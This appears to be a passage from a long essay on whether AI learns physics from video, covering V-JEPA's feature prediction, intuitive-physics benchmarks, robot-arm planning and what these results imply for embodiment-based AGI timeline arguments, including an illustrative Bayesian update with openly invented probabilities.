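Xie and colleagues found that newer generators and those with more parameters tended to rank higher on their tests of direction and causality. When prompted to show someone wiping a dirty plate, Wan2.2 removed the dirt step by step, while in clips from lower-ranked generators the dirt reappeared or smeared. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 came first in Xie and colleagues' ranking, in Principia and in the lamp tests. Because these tests used quite different methods, their agreement suggests a real improvement over earlier generators rather than a quirk of one benchmark.

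So the defence holds for situations within the range of the training data, where Kang and colleagues also found steady gains. It fails in their tests outside that range, where the error stayed high at every size. How much that matters depends on how often real use goes beyond the data. Ordinary falls and slides rarely would, yet current generators still make mistakes on them, so better coverage alone can't fix the problem.

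Contact between objects looks especially hard for video generators to get right. No generator scored above 0.074 on pushing blocks in Principia, and the larger Wan2.2 did worse than the smaller one. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained Wan2.2 on a block that rocks and strikes the floor. Each impact should slow the block's rotation sharply, but the generated drop in speed was only 31% of the correct one. They suggest that errors during an impact add little to the training loss because the impact is over almost at once, whereas the lengthening of a pendulum's swing affects every cycle. Impacts are common in footage, but each one takes up very few frames. Zidan and colleagues leave open whether passively watching video can ever be enough to learn such events, or whether a system has to act on objects and observe the results.

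## Learning from video to anticipate events and to act

The errors in generated video may come from how generators are trained, not from a limit on what models can learn from video. A generator has to produce the whole picture, while LeCun's JEPA design predicts only an abstract summary of it. If LeCun is right to prefer the summary, a network trained this way on enough video should learn how objects behave, and a robot should be able to plan with that knowledge.

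Learning from video could help a system anticipate physical events, control a robot, or reason better about other subjects. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others, and the boldest predictions of grounding theories are about reasoning.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

The method is called joint-embedding prediction, and Meta's video version, introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), is V-JEPA. Software cuts a clip into small blocks and removes some of them. An encoder turns the remaining blocks, x, into lists of numbers called features. A second network, the predictor, then estimates the features that an encoder would give to the missing blocks of the full clip, y. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the loss as

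L = ‖P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

P is the predictor, E is the encoder, and Δ marks where the missing blocks were. The double bars with a subscript 1 add up the absolute differences. If the target features of a block are (0.8, −0.2) and the predictor gives (0.5, 0.1), the loss is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. V-JEPA's encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable because its features don't have to contain enough to redraw the picture, unlike the compressed clips that video generators work on.

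This freedom creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder gave every clip the same features, such as all zeros, the predictor could always output zeros and the loss would be perfect, although the network had learned nothing. Two measures prevent this in practice. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the target as fixed and never adjusts it to match the prediction. The target also comes from a separate copy of the encoder, whose weights θ̄ are a running average of the main encoder's weights θ:

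θ̄_new = α × θ̄_old + (1 − α) × θ

With α at 0.99, for example, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the main encoder at each step. The constant solution still has zero loss, so these measures don't guarantee that training will avoid it. Other researchers add a penalty that keeps features varied.

In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Apple first train the target encoder to predict pixels, then hold it fixed and train a second network to predict its features. They report state-of-the-art results on video benchmarks that test a frozen encoder. Pixel prediction can therefore supply good targets, which weakens the claim that pixels are the wrong thing to learn from.

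The loss also trains the model to make a single prediction, although a ball balanced on a ridge could roll either way. *VJEPA* (2026), in which the V stands for "variational", predicts a probability distribution over possible features. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far checked this method only in theory and toy experiments.

### Surprise at an impossible event

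Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and timing how long they look at each. A longer look suggests surprise. *IntPhys* (2018) turned this idea into a benchmark for machines, and *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to V-JEPA. The network receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the features of the next ones. The researchers define surprise as the distance between the predicted features and those of the real frames. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in two clips, but comes out again in only one. The network is right if its surprise is greater for the clip in which the ball never reappears.

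V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where guessing would give about 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues had to test the language models differently, by showing them both clips and asking which was impossible.

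The researchers did not train V-JEPA on the benchmarks, but they chose the number of opening frames that gave each model its best score, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA also had different training data, so comparing them is an imperfect test of predicting pixels against predicting features.

Garrido and colleagues also trained a version on just 128 hours of distinct video, and it still scored above 70% on every property they considered. They kept total training equal to 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, and the result doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as an infant.

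V-JEPA did best on properties of single objects, such as whether an object still exists when out of sight. It was close to chance on collisions and solidity, which involve two objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such events may be too rare in the training videos, that the frame rate may be too low to capture them, or that a system may have to interact with objects itself to learn about them.

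### A harder test and the results since

Some of the same Meta researchers then helped build a more realistic test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos made in a game engine, with natural lighting, moving cameras and objects that pass out of view. Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it, and the ball either bounces or rolls straight on. It should bounce exactly when there is a brick, so a model can't find the impossible clips just by recognising a brick or a bounce. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

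| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | features | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | features | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | mainly text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's lead almost disappears on the new test. V-JEPA 2, which trained on far more video, was the best model, but Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for the main set. They ran the held-out set once, and V-JEPA 2's score there corresponds to 97 correct pairs out of 172, which guessing would match or beat about one time in twenty.

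Cosmos-4B, a video generator from Nvidia, scored almost as well as V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys, the older test. This also weakens the case against generators, since it shows that a network can do well on the test without predicting JEPA features.

More realistic experience didn't help either. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours, scored 52%. Bordes and colleagues' best run of V-JEPA 2 scored more than five points higher than that 52%, so the choice of settings can matter more than the differences between models. The 472 hours are also only about 3% of LeCun's estimate of a four-year-old's waking life, and Su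 and colleagues acknowledge that children see far more.

The most recent scores are higher but come from an easier method. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained a small classifier on each network's internal activity to judge whether a video was physically possible. Every network scored between roughly 55% and 68% on each of the four physical principles. The video generators did about as well as the networks that predict features. The generators were slightly better on solidity, and the feature networks were better on whether objects keep their shape. A trained classifier can find information that a network holds but doesn't use in its own predictions, so these results don't show that the networks have improved since 2025. They count against the idea that generators learn less physics because they produce images.

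Even a good score would need careful interpretation. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) notes that a benchmark can't fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to follow motion. Generators are also hard to compare with V-JEPA 2, which doesn't produce images, so *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) judged its generators by pixel error or visual similarity and V-JEPA 2 by the similarity of features.

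### What people will do next

Video training has clearer benefits for recognising and anticipating human actions. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2 and trained a small classifier on its features for each task. On a benchmark of hand movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, compared with 49.9% to 55.4% for three strong encoders trained on still images. These encoders were better than V-JEPA 2 at naming objects in photographs, so the difference fits what one would expect video to add, though the encoders also had different training data.

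In another test, the system is given a video of someone cooking and must predict what the person will do one second after the clip ends. V-JEPA 2 included the right action among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged across types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system. The score rose steadily with the network's size. For one clip where the person went on to wash the sink, V-JEPA 2 ranked that action first, followed by turning on the water. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead, and the test covers only kitchens and a fixed list of actions.

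### A robot arm that plans in features

To control a robot, a model must predict the effects of the robot's own movements as well as what comes next. Assran and colleagues therefore trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. The encoder, with up to a billion parameters, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video without any information about actions. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had operated by remote control. For each frame, the new predictor receives the gripper's position and next movement and predicts the features of the next frame.

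The robot gets a picture of the goal, for example a cup in the gripper. If z is the features of the current view, s the gripper's position and z_g the features of the goal picture, the planner looks for the movements a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

The system tries 800 random movements, keeps the ones whose predicted features come closest to the goal, tries 800 more like those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes the first movement, the camera takes another picture, and the planning starts again.

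Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of the training data. They compared it with Octo, which was trained to imitate the movements in over a million robot recordings, then trained further on the collection that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from. In the second laboratory, they also compared it with an earlier Cosmos generator, further trained on the same collection. The table shows the percentage of successes in ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

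| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

These are good results for so little robot data, but in the last two columns a single attempt changes the score by ten points. The arm also succeeded at placing the cup more often than at grasping it, although placing it requires a grasp. That could be luck, or it could be because the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures in the placing task, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so the system didn't have to work out the order of the steps. Assran and colleagues also tried different camera positions by hand before finding one that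 worked well.

The comparison with Cosmos partly reflects speed. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidate movements. V-JEPA 2 was about 150 times as fast per candidate because it doesn't render the result. Cosmos might have done better with the same number of candidates, but it would be too slow to use on a real robot.

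These results don't isolate the contribution of internet video, because Octo and Cosmos differ from V-JEPA 2 in design as well as training. A controlled test would train the same predictor on the same 62 hours of robot data, but with an encoder that had never learned from internet video. Tong and colleagues' navigation experiment comes closer, since replacing half of the navigation data with ordinary video improved planning.

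### The 2026 successors

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's next version, which also trains the network on the blocks it can see, so that its features represent more precisely where things are. Its score rose only from 39.7% to 40.8% on the kitchen test, and from 77.3% (for the best version of V-JEPA 2) to 77.7% on hand movements. But its success rate at grasping with a real robot rose by 20 points. Better control evidently doesn't depend on much better anticipation, and a more precise representation of the scene may be enough.

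Some robot systems now use V-JEPA only for its features. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) freezes the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and uses it to process generated images that show the robot what to do. It leaves out the V-JEPA predictor, so the robot benefits from the visual features learned in pretraining but not from V-JEPA's predictions of the future.

Other work has addressed weaknesses in planning. Assran and colleagues encoded each frame of robot video separately, and a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports a "velocity blind spot" in world models of this type and confirms it in the networks the developers released. Representing position and motion separately corrected the problem and improved planning. *H-JEPA* (2026) is about long sequences of steps and *JEPA Dots* (2026) is about goals given in words, both of which Assran and colleagues had listed as unsolved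 problems.

Generators have improved too. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a version of the Physics-IQ benchmark, the larger model in Nvidia's Cosmos 3 family scored 39.5 and the smaller one 29.1, while Sora 2 scored 26.5 and the paper's own system 41.2. These scores measure how closely a clip matches reality, not whether a robot could use the model to choose its movements, and the earlier Cosmos failed at manipulation partly because it was slow.

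PhiZero is a compromise between drawing future frames and predicting abstractly. A vision-language model reads the first frame and a short instruction, then describes what will change using 256 symbols from a vocabulary that the researchers derived from video. Wan2.2, a video generator, then turns the symbols into a clip. On one benchmark, PhiZero scored almost double the 21.2 that Wan2.2 scored alone, but on WorldModelBench the score rose only from 7.98 to 8.19. PhiZero's generator and vision-language model also had extra training on selected clips, which could account for some of the gain. Shang and colleagues chose a vision-language model partly for its common-sense knowledge, so some of PhiZero's ability to anticipate events may come from text.

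### Whether any of this improves general reasoning

V-JEPA 2 can't read or write, so it needs an attached language model to answer questions in words. Assran and colleagues attached one with about 8 billion parameters and reported the best results for that size on several video question-answering tests, including 84.0% on PerceptionTest. On MVP, which pairs nearly identical videos that have opposite answers, the system got both answers right 44.5% of the time. V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without any language, could therefore supply a language model with a good deal of information about a scene.

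The language model still does the reasoning in this arrangement, and the questions are about what happens in the videos. To show a general gain in reasoning, the combined system would have to solve text-only problems in mathematics, logic or code better than the same language model without video. Assran and colleagues tested motion, anticipation, robot control and questions about videos, which can't show such a gain. The nearest evidence comes from Tong and colleagues, whose model's ability to predict text hardly changed after half a trillion tokens of video. But that model learned by removing noise from frames, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from V-JEPA's method.

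Zidan and colleagues suggest that world models could themselves become reasoning engines, using imagined scenes in place of written steps. One of their examples is LCDrive, which predicts the results of possible manoeuvres before committing to a path. This is a kind of reasoning, and a natural use for a model of how scenes change, but it concerns where to move, and nobody doubts that video can help with that.

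### Watching and acting

V-JEPA's results on single objects count somewhat against the view that a system must act to learn about the world. It learned that hidden objects continue to exist, at least in simple scenes, from videos that people had filmed. Its failures on collisions and solidity fit that view better. Su and colleagues also suspect that children learn physics partly by connecting their own movements with what they see. Head cameras don't record those movements, so they recommend video that comes with measurements of motion. Neither they nor Garrido and colleagues tested whether training on such data improves a model's scores.

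Robot planning requires action data, because a network trained only on video can't predict what a command to the gripper will do. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study that credits the success of JEPA planners to the combination of taking the action as input and predicting in feature space. The amount of action data can be tiny. V-JEPA 2 had less than one hour of it for every 16,000 hours of video, but could plan only after training on it. The small amount therefore doesn't show that action matters little, just as LeCun's count of bytes didn't show that sight matters more than language.

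V-JEPA 2 still falls well short of what theorists of embodiment ask for. People chose the movements in its training data, and although the robot takes a new image after each movement, the network doesn't learn from the result. It receives images and the gripper's position but no sense of force or touch, so it can't learn what Bisk and colleagues say we learn by holding an orange. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* holds that acting shapes perception, but Assran and colleagues froze the encoder before the robot training, so acting couldn't change how the model perceives. Theorists of embodiment would have much stronger evidence if an encoder that kept learning from its own actions did better on collisions and solidity than one trained only on video.

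## What the record implies for embodiment-based timelines

Some well-known researchers think language models lack something that only perception or action can supply, and that human-level AI will therefore take longer than the leading laboratories expect. Their forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. The argument runs:

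1. General intelligence needs sensory grounding.
2. Present AI systems lack it.
3. Supplying it will take a long time.
4. So AGI is far off.

The experiments with images, sound and video provide evidence about whether general intelligence needs grounding and whether present systems have it, but almost none about how long grounding would take to achieve.

The argument also has to use "grounding" in the same sense throughout. If grounding means receiving sensory data, present systems don't lack it, since GPT-4 had some in 2023 and most leading models have some now. If it means having a body that senses and acts, present language models lack it, but then experiments with pictures are weak evidence on whether intelligence needs it. Citing models' trouble with pictures to show what is missing, and the state of robotics to show how long the remedy will take, mixes the two senses and makes the argument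 look stronger than it is.

No study in this literature measured how long a need for embodiment would delay AGI. The nearest evidence is V-JEPA 2, which needed little robot data to plan simple arm movements but usually failed to grasp a box. That result could suggest that a little action data can teach a model a lot, or that robots are still clumsy. Researchers are already working on embodiment alongside language models, so even if it takes ten years, it need not delay AGI by ten years.

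### An update with invented numbers

How much the experiments should change a reader's view depends on what the reader believed before and how likely the results were under each belief. The probabilities below are made up to show the method, and readers should substitute their own.

The result to explain is that when Wu and colleagues added pictures to training, average scores on text-only tests stayed about level, while scores on spatial questions asked in words went up. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a result E:

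P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of H before the result, and P(E | H) is the chance of seeing this result if H is true. P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses. The table applies the rule to the four predictions. Someone could believe more than one, but the arithmetic is simpler if each stands for a reader's single best guess.

| Prediction | Before | Chance of this result | Product | After |
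|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only models stall | 30% | 0.20 | 0.060 | 23% |
| Senses bring large general gains | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 5% |
| Gains are confined to spatial and sensory matters | 25% | 0.60 | 0.150 | 57% |
| No gain on questions in words | 20% | 0.20 | 0.040 | 15% |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.2625. Large general gains get the lowest chance because the text-only model did slightly better on average when both models had the same total training tokens. The stall prediction gets 0.20 because the largest model had only 3 billion active parameters, too few to show whether text-only models eventually hit a ceiling. If pictures never help with text questions, the spatial gain would have to come from captions or luck.

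A reader who started much more confident in large general gains, at 70% with 10% for each of the others, would drop to 26%. That is a big change, but it still leaves the prediction a reasonable chance of being right.

If the first two predictions in the table are the ones that support a need for grounding, belief in that need falls from 55% to 28%. This assumption favors the argument, since senses could help a great deal without being necessary. If the reader is also 90% sure that present systems lack grounding and 70% sure that supplying it will take long, confidence in the whole argument falls from 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 35% to about 17%. The 70% stays the same because the experiments don't bear on it. The reader may have other reasons to expect a long wait, so the probability that AGI is far off could be higher than 17%.

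Doubts about the spatial result barely change this part of the calculation. If captions could easily have produced the gain, the chance of the result under "no gain" might be 0.40 instead of 0.20. The probability of confined gains would then be 50% and that of no gain 26%, but the probability that grounding is needed would only fall from 28% to 24%.

Repeating the update for every similar study would wrongly treat the studies as independent. The runs by Tong and colleagues, for example, also used small models that learned without acting, and a shared weakness could bias all the results in the same direction.

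### What a theory committed to beforehand

Bisk and colleagues predicted gains on existing benchmarks in 2020, and that prediction fared worst. A theorist of embodiment who had said at the time that pictures do little without action would have expected something closer to the actual result. If that view replaces "large general gains" in the table, and the result has a 0.30 chance under it, its probability falls only from 25% to 23%.

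Many people never said which version they held. Someone who split the 25% equally between the two versions should average the two chances, which gives 0.175, and their confidence in grounding as a whole would fall to about 15%. Six-sevenths of that 15% would be in the version that requires action, which experiments with pictures can't easily test.

Someone who adopts the action version after seeing the results can't legitimately claim that the results leave their view unchanged. They can claim this only for the share of their belief that was already in the action version.

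### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The prediction that text-only models will stall needs evidence from large models on hard, unfamiliar problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with the company's Claude model and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check each step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean certified it after checking it with several independent programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

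International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, using an internal version of Claude, steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, and the institute offering a $1 million prize for the problem had not decided whether to award it. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge also claims a more general one.

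The proof is strong evidence against the view that a system must have a body to do advanced mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about the role of images in training. Anthropic's released Claude models accept images, so this one very probably trained on them. Wu and colleagues' mixed results on mathematics make images an unlikely source of Claude's ability, but the models they studied were tiny by comparison, and nobody has published an otherwise identical text-only version of the model that Alpöge used.

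Bender and Koller accept unit tests as partial grounding, and Lean's proof checker does something similar by accepting or rejecting each step. If Claude worked with the checker's feedback, they could say that it had more than form to learn from. That would preserve the claim that meaning needs grounding, but it would also mean that software can supply the grounding without senses, which would not support a forecast that depends on building robots.

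### Replies on behalf of grounding theories

The most important reply is that images without action are not embodiment. This fairly describes the experiments, since almost all the models learned from pictures and films that people had made. But on its own, the reply only protects the theory. It leads to a new prediction when combined with the claim that models that learn from the results of their own actions will do better on mathematics, logic or code than models given the same amount of recorded video.

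Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes one suggestion of this kind. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese-language report from late November 2026, describes a paper in which he argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. He proposes that AI systems run embodied simulations in virtual environments to build physical intuition before they derive a formula or write code. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same problems and letting only one use the simulator. If Zahavy is right, models might also gain the missing experience fairly quickly, because simulators run faster than robots and their mistakes cause no physical damage.

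The word "action" needs to be defined as carefully as "grounding". AI agents already use software tools, run programs and respond to the results, so present systems act unless only physical action counts. A theorist who counts only physical action should explain why pushing a cup teaches a system something relevant to algebra that running a program doesn't.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, said in an interview in 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) that spatial intelligence need not involve embodied intelligence, which requires something physical. On her account, a system could learn a great deal about space without having a body. She also said that embodied intelligence is about more than robots, since headsets and smart glasses can let people sense and interact with the world in new ways.

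The objection that late fusion comes too late led to a new prediction, that models trained on words and pictures from the start would show the missing gains. Wu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both trained models this way and found no large general gain, though the objection does explain some earlier disappointments.

A defender can answer that these models were too small. This is plausible, because some abilities in the same runs appeared only in the larger models. When Wu and colleagues put worked examples with pictures into the prompt, the smallest model didn't improve, but three examples raised the largest model's average score on 21 visual tests by 2.4 points. The gains were most consistent on spatial questions. To make this answer a prediction, the defender has to name a size at which text-only reasoning should start to benefit. Otherwise, someone can always say that the next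 model will show the benefit.

Others say that researchers have used too little visual data, or used it badly. The first claim is testable, because if it's right, the benefit should grow with the amount of data. So far, the benefit hasn't clearly grown in either Wu and colleagues' runs or Tong and colleagues'.

The "badly used" reply is harder to test, because there is always another method to try. Li's company, World Labs, has proposed a specific remedy. It builds models of three-dimensional scenes, and in July 2026 it bought SceniX, a robot-simulation startup. According to 钛媒体's report on the purchase, *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*, models that learn only from video lack physical and spatial consistency, so they can't give robots useful feedback. If three-dimensional simulation provides what ordinary video lacks, a language model trained on it should improve more than one trained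 on the same amount of video. Until someone specifies such a comparison, the theory's defenders can use this reply to explain away any poor result.

The remaining reply is that benchmarks favour text. The 16 tests in Wu and colleagues' average are four broad exams, two coding tests, two of mathematics, two of trivia, four of common sense, one set of logic and language puzzles, and SpatialEval. Because each test counts equally, an eight-point gain on SpatialEval would raise the average by only half a point, so a flat average can hide a real improvement. But the list does include PIQA, a test of physical common sense written by a team that Bisk led. And if visual training improves only spatial scores, and text tests miss that improvement, the result doesn't support the claim that *general* intelligence needs the senses. The reply would become a new prediction if its supporters named in advance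 the other text-only tests on which visual training should help.

### Where the forecasters stood in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, to build world models that predict the consequences of actions. In March 2026, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as saying that language models are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reported a milder view from a Paris conference on 17 June, where he said that building better language models could be one path but was "kind of a slow way". He also ruled out "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a year.

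If language models can reach human level slowly, grounding is not strictly necessary and the dispute is about speed, which doesn't matter if they can't reach it at all. By late November, IT之家 reported, LeCun was again saying that training on text alone would never reach human level. This is compatible with his June remarks if the better language models he had in mind then also learn from other kinds of data, as the leading ones already do.

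In the same November interview, LeCun repeated his comparison between what a child sees and what a language model reads. By his new figures, the child takes in less than twice as much data as the model, compared with about 58 times as much by his 2024 figures. He draws the same conclusion from both, so it must rest more on the kind of data than on the amount.

On a Hoover Institution podcast released on 21 October, Li said that life did not begin with language, and that intelligence started to evolve when animals such as trilobites first sensed light some 500 million years ago. 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026) reports these remarks and her view that spatial intelligence, not the language model, is the next frontier. The evolutionary history is a good reason to think that perception matters to animals, but it doesn't show that a machine has to acquire abilities in the same order. Language models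 learned to write proofs before anyone had a robot that could reliably clear a table. Li's claim is also about what AI should learn next, and it doesn't imply a long wait.

Investors and chipmakers take the spatial approach seriously. The Indian Express's *Why AMD is buying World Labs* (2026) reports that AMD agreed in September to pay $8.2 billion in stock for Li's company and could use it to develop robots and other AI for the physical world. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March. These investments may help supply grounding sooner, whether or not general intelligence needs it.

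Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner than LeCun does. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, reports that he now expects it within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously, which is a reason to give his exact dates a little less weight.

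His list of what is missing matters more for the embodiment argument than his dates. In an April 2026 interview, he named continuous learning, memory, more dependable reasoning and consistency. None of these is a sense or a body, although a theorist could argue that people acquire some of them by acting in the world. Someone who agreed with his list could still expect a long wait for reasons other than embodiment, since continuous learning may prove hard.

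Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, was bolder still. He said in October that superintelligent AI could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He added that some models were already superhuman in specific fields but struggled with tasks people find easy. Turner and Hassabis expect current progress to continue, but not from text alone, since most of the models they are talking about also learn from images. The two men disagree with LeCun about whether systems built around language will keep improving as engineers add other data and training methods.

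### Video as more training data

Pictures and video could affect timelines even if grounding theories are wrong, because they are another source of training data as high-quality text runs out.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest how soon text might become a limit. In their fits, the best number of text tokens grows roughly as the 0.35 power of the computation spent on text, so ten times the computation requires about 2.2 times as many tokens, with the rest going into a larger model. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 45 trillion for the next tenfold increase. LeCun says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the small models used to fit the rule, and developers can also use private, repeated or machine-written text.

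Video could easily supply the missing tokens. At 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, 20 trillion tokens would take about 22 million hours of video. V-JEPA 2's training set of more than a million hours would already provide nearly a trillion.

Quality is the harder problem, because these tokens are poor substitutes for text. If the substitution rate in Wu and colleagues' largest mixture held at 20 trillion tokens, adding 6 trillion multimodal tokens would be equivalent to adding a little over 2 trillion text tokens. Even this probably overstates the value of video, since *More Than Seeing* suggests that much of the benefit came from captions and surrounding prose.

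Video would add much more training data for visual skills than for reasoning in words. If progress depends on ever more text, a text shortage could delay AGI, so someone who rejects grounding theories could still forecast a long wait. The shortage would matter less if developers can get further gains from reinforcement learning on hard problems, as Mistral did.

### Separate dates for cognitive and physical work

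Forecasts of "AGI" can refer to two different systems. Hassabis means one with the full cognitive range of the human brain, which leaves open whether it could do physical tasks such as cooking. Others mean one that could do any human job, including plumbing and nursing. A person who expects AI to match people at desk work in 2029 and at physical work in 2037 (again, invented dates) would have a short timeline for the first system and a longer one for the second.

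Machines must be able to perceive and act to do physical work, whichever theory of meaning is right. The errors in generated video and V-JEPA 2's mixed results with boxes and cups are therefore direct evidence about when machines will be able to do physical work. They are evidence about the timeline for cognitive work only if reasoning requires grounding, and the experiments with added senses have weakened the case for that.

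LeCun's reply to Elon Musk on 22 November shows how easily the two dates get mixed up. Musk had said after the Riemann proof that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered with his usual example of the 17-year-old learner driver and said that nobody had level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. This is a good objection if superintelligence means doing everything better than people, but a poor one if Musk's claim concerns mathematics, because failing at driving doesn't make a proof less correct.

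Users also replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's own example counts against the view that the main obstacle is a lack of sensory data. He said Musk has billions of hours of driving data. If that much experience hasn't been enough, the obstacle is more likely to be how systems learn from the data, or their lack of a chance to act and see what happens, than the amount of data.

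The two dates may also depend on each other. AI that is good at mathematics and programming could help engineers design robots, write simulators and find better ways to learn from video, which would let AI do physical work sooner. Some delays would remain, because people would still have to build the robots and test them around fragile objects and people.
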